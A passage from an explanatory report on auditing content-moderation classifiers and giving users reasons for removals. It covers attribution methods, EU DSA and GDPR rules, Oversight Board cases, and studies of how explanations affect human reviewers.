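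The audit also doesn't show how Facebook or TikTok moderates content, because queries to a public service can't reach a large platform's own routers, hash banks and account signals.

### Inferring rules from removals alone

An auditor can study a platform's real decisions by collecting posts and recording which ones disappear. *Decoding the Rule Book* (Kim, Beniwal and colleagues, 2025) took this approach to 97 communities on Reddit, where volunteer moderators enforce each community's own rules. It used an existing collection of 2.8 million comments from 2016 and 2017. Its creators had saved comments as they appeared and checked a day later which ones moderators had removed.

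Kim and colleagues trained a separate model for each community. During training, they split each comment into two parts at random and had a BERT model score each part separately. They trained the model so that the sum of the two scores predicted whether moderators removed the comment, which taught it to score short phrases on their own. Scoring the same list of phrases with each community's model shows where the communities' moderation differs.

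In a fantasy football community, the phrases "thinking about starting" and "should I use" strongly predicted removal. They fit a written rule against threads about one's own team. In a video game community, place names such as "Utah" and "San Francisco" scored unusually high, apparently because moderators there are strict about staying on topic. Some game and company names also scored high, and the removed comments often criticised a company, which no written rule clearly forbids.

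Written rules were a poor guide to what moderators did in a study by Kim and colleagues. ChatGPT predicted removals with an F1 score of 0.70 when given only the community's name and 0.68 when also given the full rules. A BERT model trained on past removals reached 0.81. These results support studying moderators' decisions as well as written policies.

However, the resulting scores are attributions for a stand-in model. They show which phrases correlated with removal, not which caused it. The researchers had no parent comments or thread titles, so they couldn't tell whether a question about someone's team had been posted in the wrong thread. The removed comments in their data cover May 2016 to March 2017, while the comments that stayed up come only from October and November 2016. A topic popular in some other month could therefore look forbidden.

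The balance of the data can also mislead. Kim and colleagues suspected that some communities remove nearly any mention of their moderators. They used language models to help write 50 uncritical comments containing the word "mod", and 16 of 60 classifiers flagged all 50. They also report that in 16% of communities, moderators had removed over 90% of the comments with that word. But half the comments in their dataset are removed ones, compared with about 5% on Reddit. If they counted within that dataset, a 90% removal rate corresponds to about 32% on Reddit (odds of 9 × 5/95), which is still far above average but means that most such comments would stay up.

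Hartmann and colleagues could change one word and measure the effect, but only in services they could query. Kim and colleagues studied decisions that affected real users but couldn't change anything. An auditor could combine the approaches by using removals to find words that may have triggered them, then swapping those words to test their effect, wherever the system accepts queries.

### Prices, rate limits and hidden versions

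Queries take time and cost money. The table uses the limits and prices that Hartmann and colleagues reported. It assumes comments of 240 characters, or roughly 40 words.

| Service | Queries per second | Time for a million queries | Cost of a million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 1 | 12 days | free |
| Microsoft (paid) | 10 | 28 hours | $400 |
| Google | 10 | 28 hours | $1,200 |
| Amazon | 20 | 14 hours | $240 |
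| OpenAI | 25 | 11 hours | free |

For a single disputed comment these costs are trivial, since two thousand queries to Google's service would cost $2.40. They become an obstacle when an auditor wants attributions for thousands of posts in several languages, repeated every few months. Choosing queries more carefully reduces the number needed, and *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) develops a method for doing this in fairness audits of language models. Hartmann and colleagues, some of whom also wrote that paper, cite it in their 2026 paper on Perspective's closure as evidence that the remaining obstacle to outside audits is governance rather than technique. The outlook seems worse for the big platforms' own systems, because a more efficient method doesn't help an auditor who isn't allowed to query them.

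More funding doesn't let auditors see or control which version of a model they are testing. OpenAI offers its moderation model under a name that points to the latest version, so the model can change between two stages of an audit. Auditors could detect a change by rescoring a fixed set of posts, but only the provider can restore the old version.

### Missing context and training data

Outside auditors can seldom see or vary the account history, conversation or linked pages that a platform's system may use. Swapping words can show that "gay" raises a sentence's score, but not whether the platform would have considered that the author is gay and was talking to friends. Supplying that context means giving auditors personal data about authors and the people they talk to. Hartmann and colleagues point out that sharing this data poses the greatest risk to the groups that moderation is supposed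 to protect.

Auditors who can't see the training data can't always tell whether a classifier generalizes well or was trained on the test data. Amazon's accuracy on Civil Comments was 92%, far higher than on the other datasets. *Watching the Watchers* suggests that Amazon probably trained its model on those comments, which have been public for years. If so, the low error rates in the first column of the table are weak evidence of how well the service handles new comments.

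Training data also matters for explaining a measured bias. Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. The cause might be too few Hindi examples, the annotators who labelled them, or the instructions those annotators received. Jigsaw's public definition calls a comment toxic if it is rude and likely to make someone leave the discussion, but its instructions let annotators apply the label if either was true. Outsiders could discover this mismatch because Jigsaw published part of its annotation scheme, but they can't determine how much the mismatch contributed to any particular score.

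Companies give two main reasons for keeping the details of a classifier secret, which are that the details may be trade secrets and that they may help people evade it. The second concern is legitimate, since abusers could use a list of the words that lower a score to avoid detection. But Jigsaw published model cards, some evaluation data and advice on thresholds for years, which suggests that other providers could disclose more.

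### Which kind of access would help

Casper and colleagues' levels of access help sort these obstacles. More black-box access, through a higher rate limit or a lower price, would let auditors do more of what they already do. White-box access would add gradients and internal concepts and let auditors compute on a copy of the model without any rate limit. Auditors need outside-the-box access to learn the threshold, the rules that combine several scores and the account signals that fed into a decision.

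In a dispute about one removal, an auditor would probably learn more from documentation of the deployed system and a few hundred queries than from the weights alone, which don't show whether the classifier was responsible.

### The end of Perspective

Perspective, the most studied of the five services, closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw stopped considering requests for access and for higher quotas in February, so auditors who start late cannot apply for a faster rate. At one query a second, an auditor can make about 2.7 million queries in December, enough for leave-one-out tests on some 65,000 comments of 40 words. Anyone who may later need to explain a comment's Perspective score has to score the versions with one word removed before the service closes.

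Hartmann and colleagues released scores for 77 datasets, with record identifiers in place of the texts to avoid republishing abusive or restricted material. Researchers therefore have to get each dataset from its source, and some posts may be gone. The scores still allow some checks. If a dataset contains the same sentence with different groups' names, researchers can use the archived scores as a swap test without scoring anything new. For ordinary comments, they can compare the average scores of posts with and without a word, but this shows only a correlation.

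Hartmann and colleagues have asked Google to release the model versions for each language and the instructions for annotators. Releasing the weights would help attribution more than any archive, because anyone could then score any altered comment without a rate limit. Detoxify, which was trained on Jigsaw's public data and so reflects Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, is an imperfect substitute.

### What EU law lets outsiders obtain

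The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives outsiders some rights of access to very large platforms and search engines (those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU). These rights cover systems that auditors cannot query, but exclude many that they can, because a moderation service sold to developers is not itself a platform. Hartmann and colleagues noted in 2025 that Jigsaw had no duty to provide such access, although Google did.

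Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires each very large platform to pay for an independent audit of its compliance every year. The platform has to give the auditor access to relevant data and premises and answer questions. The access required by law goes well beyond black-box access, but the auditor's task is to judge whether the company met its legal duties, which does not require explaining individual removals.

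The 2026 audits also have large gaps. According to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026), many auditors gave no verdict on areas that regulators were investigating, because the regulators had information the auditors lacked. KPMG, for example, did not assess TikTok's transparency obligations or its tools for reporting illegal content. Other auditors did contradict the companies that paid them; FTI Consulting, for example, rated Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year running.

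Article 40 is more promising for attribution because it lets researchers request a platform's internal data. According to Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), they must show that the data is necessary and proportionate for studying systemic risks, such as threats to fundamental rights. Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator, handles most requests because most of the largest platforms have their EU headquarters in Ireland. A researcher studying whether a platform wrongly removes counter-speech might qualify, but a person disputing a single removal would be unlikely to.

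*Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*, a guide from the law firm Matheson, describes how a national regulator assesses a researcher's application for data and, if it approves, sends the platform a formal request. The platform can ask for changes, for instance to protect confidential information, and a dispute can go to mediation. Platforms may suggest how researchers should get access, but the regulator decides, according to the detailed rules on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Access can be through an interface for automated queries or a secure computing environment. *Verified Researchers and Data Access*, from the Croatian regulator HAKOM, adds that platforms have to document the data, including a log of changes, which would help with the problem of hidden versions.

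It is still unsettled what data researchers can ask for. At a meeting in Paris on 17 November 2026, Victor Alamercery of the European Commission said the law covers information researchers had never been able to obtain, such as the results of tests on algorithms (Alliancy, *DSA, EHDS*). Platforms must publish catalogues of their internal data so that researchers know what exists. But Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, points out that the law never defines "data", and that platforms tend to read it as aggregated, anonymised datasets that they have defined in advance.

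That reading would rule out most attribution. Stored logs could show which component removed a post, what the score was and how close that score was to the threshold. But like the Perspective archive, they contain no scores for altered versions of the post. To get those, a researcher would need permission to run new inputs through the model. A secure environment could allow this, but it is unclear whether a regulator could order a platform to provide one under the researchers' provision. Article 40 separately lets regulators require a platform to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms, so a regulator may be better placed than a researcher to get such tests done.

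Access to platform data has been slow. One research team applied for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. The Irish regulator rejected the request on 19 February 2026 for failing five of seven criteria, partly because the team had not sufficiently shown that it could keep the data secure (DSA Observatory, *If at first you don’t succeed*, 2026). By 20 May, researchers had filed almost 50 requests, but none had received data (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026). On 19 May, the European Commission had met platforms to prepare for the first approved requests (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026).

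Access to public posts is a separate right. Studies like the one on Reddit depend on it because somebody has to save posts before moderators remove them. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for making this access too difficult. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers*, cites a tracker of applications to X in which no researcher had obtained direct access. X has since promised free access and a faster application process. The Brussels Times' *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance* reports that X has six months from July 2026 to deliver, and that an external audit will follow.

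The same rules will apply to Reddit from January 2027, because the Commission designated it a very large platform on 31 August 2026, according to National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox*. Researchers could then ask for the threads and moderators' reasons that Kim and colleagues lacked. The law may also change. The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* reports that the Commission opened a consultation on the DSA on 4 December 2026 and aims to finish its evaluation by November 2027.

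### Checking an explanation that the platform supplies

The explanation a platform supplies may misrepresent the model that made the decision. Alamercery raised a similar concern about Article 40, because platforms produce the data that researchers will use to study them. He recommended comparing that data with other records, such as transparency reports and court documents. The Commission's public database of more than 45 billion moderation decisions is another possible source. Such records might contradict a claim that a person reviewed a post, but they can't confirm which word raised its score.

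An auditor can check a platform's explanation by testing what it predicts. Suppose the platform says that it removed "Calling migrants vermin is wrong" because of "vermin", and reports Shapley values of 0.30, 0.50 and −0.05 for the comment's three parts. The auditor can query the full comment and the fully masked one to check whether the values sum to the difference between the two scores. The platform could still have divided a correct total wrongly among the parts, so the auditor should ask for the scores of all eight combinations of masked and unmasked parts and recompute the values. For a longer post, the auditor can choose a few dozen altered versions and compare their scores with the explanation's predictions.

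The platform should commit to its explanation before the auditor chooses the altered versions. The auditor should also draw a random sample of decisions to check instead of accepting examples from the platform. If 10% of a platform's explanations fail such a test, a random sample of 29 has about a 95% chance of including at least one failure. A sample of that size with no failures would still be compatible with a failure rate of a few percent.

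All of this assumes the auditor is querying the model that made the decision. A platform can make that easier to verify by depositing a cryptographic fingerprint of the model, its thresholds and its rules with a regulator whenever it deploys a new version. Changing a single weight would change the fingerprint, so an auditor could later confirm that a copy matches the fingerprinted version without the platform publishing anything secret.

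The fingerprint doesn't prove that the deposited version was the one in use. To test this, the auditor can take a random sample of logged decisions from the same period and run the original inputs through the deposited copy. If 300 decisions all match, the true mismatch rate is probably below 1%. Decisions close to the threshold deserve extra checks, because two slightly different models will usually make the same decisions on everything else.

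An auditor with access to a secure environment can compute a new explanation there instead of relying on the platform's, and take away only the results. This protects trade secrets and users' data better than giving the auditor a copy of the classifier. Casper and colleagues discuss technical, physical and legal safeguards of this kind. Setting up the environment takes the platform some engineering time.

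Without such access, outsiders can test only the parts of an explanation that predict visible behaviour. If a platform says that it removes posts for containing a particular word, posts with that word should disappear more often than otherwise similar posts without it. Outsiders cannot check an explanation that refers to an internal score or a hidden account signal, so the platform's own statement is the only evidence for it.

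## Giving reasons to users and human reviewers

The user whose comment a platform removed is usually the person who most needs an explanation, because they have to decide whether to appeal and what to write. The invented comment's Shapley values (0.30 for "migrants", 0.50 for "vermin" and −0.05 for "wrong") would hardly help with either. They don't show which rule the comment supposedly broke, whether a person read it or where to send an appeal. Some users would also misread them, for example by taking 0.50 to mean that "vermin" alone was enough for removal.

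A user also needs a justification, which explains why the comment breaks the rule. An attribution explains only why the classifier returned its score, and it can do this even when the removal was a mistake and has no justification. A notice that reads only "your comment dehumanises migrants" hides this difference, because it presents the classifier's response to two words as a judgement about what the user meant.

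The reviewer of an appeal mainly needs the rule, its exceptions, the surrounding conversation and the user's argument.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

Article 17 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires hosting services, including social media platforms, to give users "a clear and specific statement of reasons" when they restrict content as illegal or contrary to their terms. The duty also covers suspended and closed accounts. According to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, it applies from the date of the restriction at the latest, however the platform imposed it. The statement has to include:

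- the type of restriction and, where relevant, its duration and the countries it covers
- the facts and circumstances the platform relied on, including, where relevant, whether it acted on a report
- any use of automation in finding the content or making the decision
- the law or term the platform relied on, and why the content falls under it
- the ways to contest the decision, which are an internal complaint, an out-of-court settlement body and the courts

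The statement must be as precise as is reasonably possible, and good enough for the user to contest the decision effectively.

Nothing in this list refers to scores or features, so Article 17 doesn't require attribution to each word. A platform could probably comply without testing what its classifier responded to, by writing "You broke our rule on hateful conduct by comparing migrants to vermin. Software found and removed your comment."

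However, the facts must be ones the platform relied on in making its decision. On a natural reading, this excludes a plausible reason that played no part in the decision. A platform that writes its notices from templates can't know whether they meet this standard unless it sometimes checks them against the classifier, which it can do with little compute by masking a few words.

### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

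The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, provides a second, narrower right. When software alone makes a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, Article 15(1)(h) entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Losing an account that supports a business is a much stronger case than losing one comment, which may not be significant enough.

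The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had weighted certain data about her equally, and the score it showed her indicated very good credit. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought she should receive the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding twelve months, so that she could check the answer.

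The Vienna court asked whether the company had to disclose the influence of each input on the rating. The Court of Justice of the European Union did not adopt that requirement, but held that the customer has a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The customer must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used, and the complexity of the calculation does not excuse the company from explaining it. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court's press release, adds that she must understand how the company used the data. That is closer to attribution, but the press release isn't binding.

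The Court also said that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. Leave-one-out tests on the decision and searches for the smallest change that would reverse it produce this kind of information. An explanation such as "We would not have removed your comment without the word 'vermin'" is therefore closer to what the Court described than a list of three Shapley values.

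The words "actually applied" matter just as much. Dun & Bradstreet's account of equal weighting did not fit the assessment that led to the refusal, and the Court held that the company must explain how it reached the actual result. In attribution terms, the law requires a faithful explanation, not just a plausible one. It is less clear how a court would apply this requirement to a neural network, because nobody wrote down its "principles".

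These rules may change. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) describes a draft from April that keeps the GDPR's general ban on fully automated decisions, with limited exceptions. The draft would clarify one exception, so that a company could call such a decision necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the governments of the member states had agreed their position on 21 October. That position would also ease some duties to inform people in low-risk situations, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. None of this is law yet, and talks with the European Parliament can begin only once Parliament has its own position, as The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*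 reports.

### What platforms write in the public database

Online platforms must also send their statements of reasons, without personal data, to the European Commission's public database. A sample record in the Commission's *API and Schema* has fields for the rule, an explanation of why the content breaks it, the facts of the decision, the countries affected, the language and the source of the complaint. One field shows whether software detected the content, and another shows to what extent the decision was automated. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, platforms can explain the facts in their own words in free-text fields.

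The record for the invented comment might therefore list the rule on hateful conduct and show that both detection and the decision to remove the comment were automated. The decisive words would appear only if the platform chose to put them in a free-text field. Because the statements are anonymised, an outsider normally could not look up the comment to check the explanation against it.

*The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) analyses the 353 million statements of reasons that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. That is about 41 a second, so software must fill in nearly all of them. Marketplaces dominate the database as a whole. According to *EU DSA — Statements of Reasons*, Google Shopping alone reports hundreds of millions of product removals a month. Totals for the whole database are therefore little help in understanding how platforms explain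 the removal of a comment.

Testing would still be possible at this volume. If all 353 million records concerned 40-word texts, leave-one-out would take about 1,700 queries a second across the eight platforms. Small classifiers could handle that on a few machines, but large language models would cost far more. A platform could also run the test only when a user appeals, if it had kept what it needs to rerun the decision.

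### The Oversight Board's decision on disabled accounts

The complaints in the Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) suggest that many users get much less than a tested explanation. The Board upheld Meta's ban of an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. Two of the account's posts showed a female journalist's face with a bullseye over it. The case, published on 4 June 2026, was the Board's first about permanently disabling a user's account.

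Attributing a classifier's score to input features would not have explained this ban, because Meta staff made the decision. The journalist complained to Meta employees she knew, and on the second internal review staff found the two threats and disabled the account. The account was close to the number of "strikes", or recorded violations, that leads to a ban, but had not reached that number. An accurate notice would therefore have named the threats as the reason and the earlier strikes as supporting evidence. A notice that mentioned only repeated violations would have misled the user about which posts mattered most.

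More than 750 public comments met the Board's terms for submission. Most came from users who didn't understand why Meta had disabled their accounts or thought the reason was wrong. Many said Meta had accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material when they had not. Others had received no explanation, or had seen Meta reject their appeals within moments. People with a grievance are more likely to comment, so these submissions can't be used to estimate how often Meta bans accounts wrongly or without explanation. But they illustrate the problem with giving only a category of violation, because a user accused of "child exploitation" can't respond without knowing which post or message the accusation concerns.

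The Board proposed principles for the whole industry. Platforms should notify users promptly of the rule they broke, the penalty and the ways to appeal, and should disclose the role of automation and of any government request. Users should keep access to this information after losing their accounts. They should be able to give written reasons for an appeal, perhaps with tags for a policy's exceptions, such as "it's satire". The Board added that an appeal is not effective if it puts the same inputs through the same automated process. It wants platforms to prioritise human review in edge cases.

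None of the principles requires word scores, and none is binding, because the Board made no formal recommendations in this pilot case. Clearer rules would also help, because even an accurate count of strikes is hard to contest when the rules conflict. According to one Meta page, a user may lose the ability to create content for 30 days at five strikes, but another page gave ten.

McConnell, a member of the Board, writes in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* that Meta's new AI support assistant makes it easier for users to see why Meta removed their content. But Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, describes a business owner in Portugal whom Meta accused of fraud and deception. A week after she appealed, Meta rejected the appeal and told her, "You cannot request another review of this decision." Users in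 the EU can also turn to an out-of-court settlement body or a court, so a notice that ended there would omit options she needed to know about.

### Do explanations help reviewers?

Highlighting the words that raised the score seems a natural way to give reviewers an attribution. Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) tested this in *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity* with 480 online workers, 80 in each of six conditions. Each worker read 48 Wikipedia comments and guessed what share of other people would call each one toxic, choosing from four ranges. The researchers deliberately included many comments that their model had misjudged, so an explanation could help only by showing workers when to overrule the model.

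| What workers saw | Correct | False negatives | False positives | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment only | 54.4% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.2 |
| Highlights | 51.4% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.8 |
| Prediction | 52.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.9 |
| Prediction and highlights | 52.4% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 10.0 |

Adding highlights to the prediction did not improve accuracy, but it saved enough time to cancel the delay that the prediction had caused. Unfaithful highlights probably don't explain the lack of improvement, because the part of the model that made the prediction received only the highlighted words. Carton and colleagues suggest that workers could already find the offensive words but had trouble judging how other people would react to them.

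Highlights alone made workers miss more toxic comments and wrongly label fewer harmless ones as toxic, probably because the workers paid less attention to text without highlighting. This is mildly reassuring for someone appealing against a wrongful removal, since it suggests that highlights don't push reviewers towards calling harmless comments toxic. But a reviewer looking for missed violations may trust an unhighlighted post too much. The workers in the study were not trained moderators and had no policy or conversation to consult. The sample was designed to detect differences of about five percentage points, so the study could have missed a small benefit.

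Explanations written as sentences may work better than highlights. *BiasX* (2023) asked 454 online workers to moderate 30 posts, of which ten were easy, ten were subtly toxic, and ten looked toxic but were harmless. Some workers saw no explanation, some saw only the name of the group a post targeted, and others saw a short explanation of what the post implied, written by experts or by the language model GPT-3.5. Expert explanations raised accuracy by 7.2 percentage points on the subtly toxic posts and by 7.7 on the harmless posts that looked toxic, a category that includes condemnations of prejudice like the invented comment.

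The machine-written explanations raised accuracy on the subtly toxic posts by only 2.4 points, and the true gain may be smaller. In one of the paper's tables, accuracy on those posts is 64.1% with expert explanations and 56.4% with machine-written ones, a gap of 7.7 points. The two reported gains imply a gap of 4.8 points. The figures may differ because the paper scored the answers in two ways. GPT-3.5 explained only 60% of these posts correctly. When it described one toxic post as harmless, 39.8% of workers judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4% without an explanation. Current models would make fewer such mistakes, but the remaining ones could still mislead reviewers.

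Showing only the name of the targeted group did not improve accuracy, but it slowed workers by about four seconds, nearly as much as a full explanation did. This is a reason to avoid notices or review screens that single out "migrants" without explaining how the comment uses the word.

Professional moderators may benefit in a different way. Calabrese and colleagues (2024) found that structured explanations made them faster.

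People may not notice when an explanation is wrong. In *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning*, Aziz (2026) had eight people rate explanations of 100 hate speech classifications. They trusted explanations of incorrect classifications 96% to 98% as much as explanations of correct ones. Adding SHAP values made explanations seem slightly more faithful but did not help people identify the faithful ones. But Aziz defined faithfulness by comparing explanations with words that human annotators had highlighted, which measures plausibility. The finding about misplaced trust doesn't depend on that definition, but it comes from only eight people.

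Participants in all of these experiments acted as reviewers or raters, so the results don't show whether authors write better appeals when they learn which words decided the outcome. Notices are supposed to make such appeals possible.

### What a platform can reasonably withhold

The main argument for giving less detailed reasons is that detail helps people evade moderation. A spammer who learns that one word triggered a removal can respell it and post again from many accounts. Without that information, the spammer might have to test up to 40 changes to a 40-word post to find the word, and each test might get an account banned. EU law partly reflects this concern, since it doesn't require platforms to give a statement of reasons for deceptive high-volume commercial content.

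The argument for keeping the decisive word secret is weaker for ordinary comments. Someone with many accounts can find the word by posting variants of a comment, but a user with one account can't safely do so, so secrecy harms that user most.

A platform can also name the decisive words without giving the exact score or threshold. People who run automated searches for a way past the classifier use the score to see which edits bring them closer, and without it they often have to guess. The user loses little, because the difference between a score of 0.80 and 0.95 doesn't affect whether the comment broke the rule.

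The conflict is sharpest for fraud and child exploitation, where offenders have the most to gain from learning the signals and a false accusation does the most damage. Constantin describes a community organiser whose accounts Meta deleted over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had seized them. The date and a description of the offending post might have let her show that she hadn't posted it, and would not have revealed how Meta detected it. Platforms could reasonably tell the user which post or activity led to the ban and disclose the detection signals only to an independent reviewer.

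Other people's privacy is a stronger reason for withholding details. Article 17 allows a platform to identify the person who reported a post only where strictly necessary. In the Oversight Board's case, the journalist could have been in more danger if the account's owner had learned of her complaint, and the Board left details out of its own decision for her safety. In a small group chat, even the words "after a report" may reveal who made it.

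Dun & Bradstreet Austria provides a procedure for some of these conflicts. If a company considers the information a trade secret, or if disclosing it would reveal other people's data, the company must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the user may see. National law cannot exclude all such information from disclosure in advance. The judgment does not discuss evasion, but a secret detection rule with commercial value might qualify as a trade secret.

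### A sample notice for the invented comment

For this notice, we assume that the platform has replayed the decision and run the tests on the classifier version that made it. The rule and the comment are invented.

> We have removed your comment "Calling migrants vermin is wrong" in all EU countries, with no end date. We have not restricted your account. Section 2 of our hateful conduct policy bans comparing people to animals or pests because of their nationality or migration status, but you may quote such a comparison to condemn it. Our software found and removed your comment because it appeared to compare migrants to vermin. Nobody had reported it, and no member of our staff has read it. The software responded to "migrants" and "vermin" together. When we ran it again with one word hidden at a time, it would have left your comment up with either of those words hidden, but would still have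 removed it with "wrong" hidden. The result can depend on what we put in place of a word. When we replaced "migrants" with "people", the software still removed the comment. These tests show what the software responded to, but do not prove that your comment broke the rule. You can appeal free of charge within six months, and you can tell us if you were quoting the comparison to condemn it or if we have otherwise misunderstood you. A person will read your comment and your reasons. You can also take the matter to a certified out-of-court dispute settlement body or to a court.

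The notice doesn't advise the author to avoid "vermin". Leaving the word out would probably have kept the comment up, but advising this would treat the classifier's mistake as the author's fault. The sentence about the exception for condemnation is the most useful one for an appeal, and neither an attribution nor a bare reference to "hateful conduct" would have told the author about that exception.

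The platform could also use the same test before it sends anything, and have a person read the comment first if the decisive words are part of a quoted or condemned insult. That reviewer should probably record a judgement before seeing the score or the decisive words, because the workers in Carton and colleagues' experiment tended to follow the model's prediction whether it was right or wrong. Reviewing in two steps takes longer, but it gives the comment's author a judgement that doesn't start from the classifier's.
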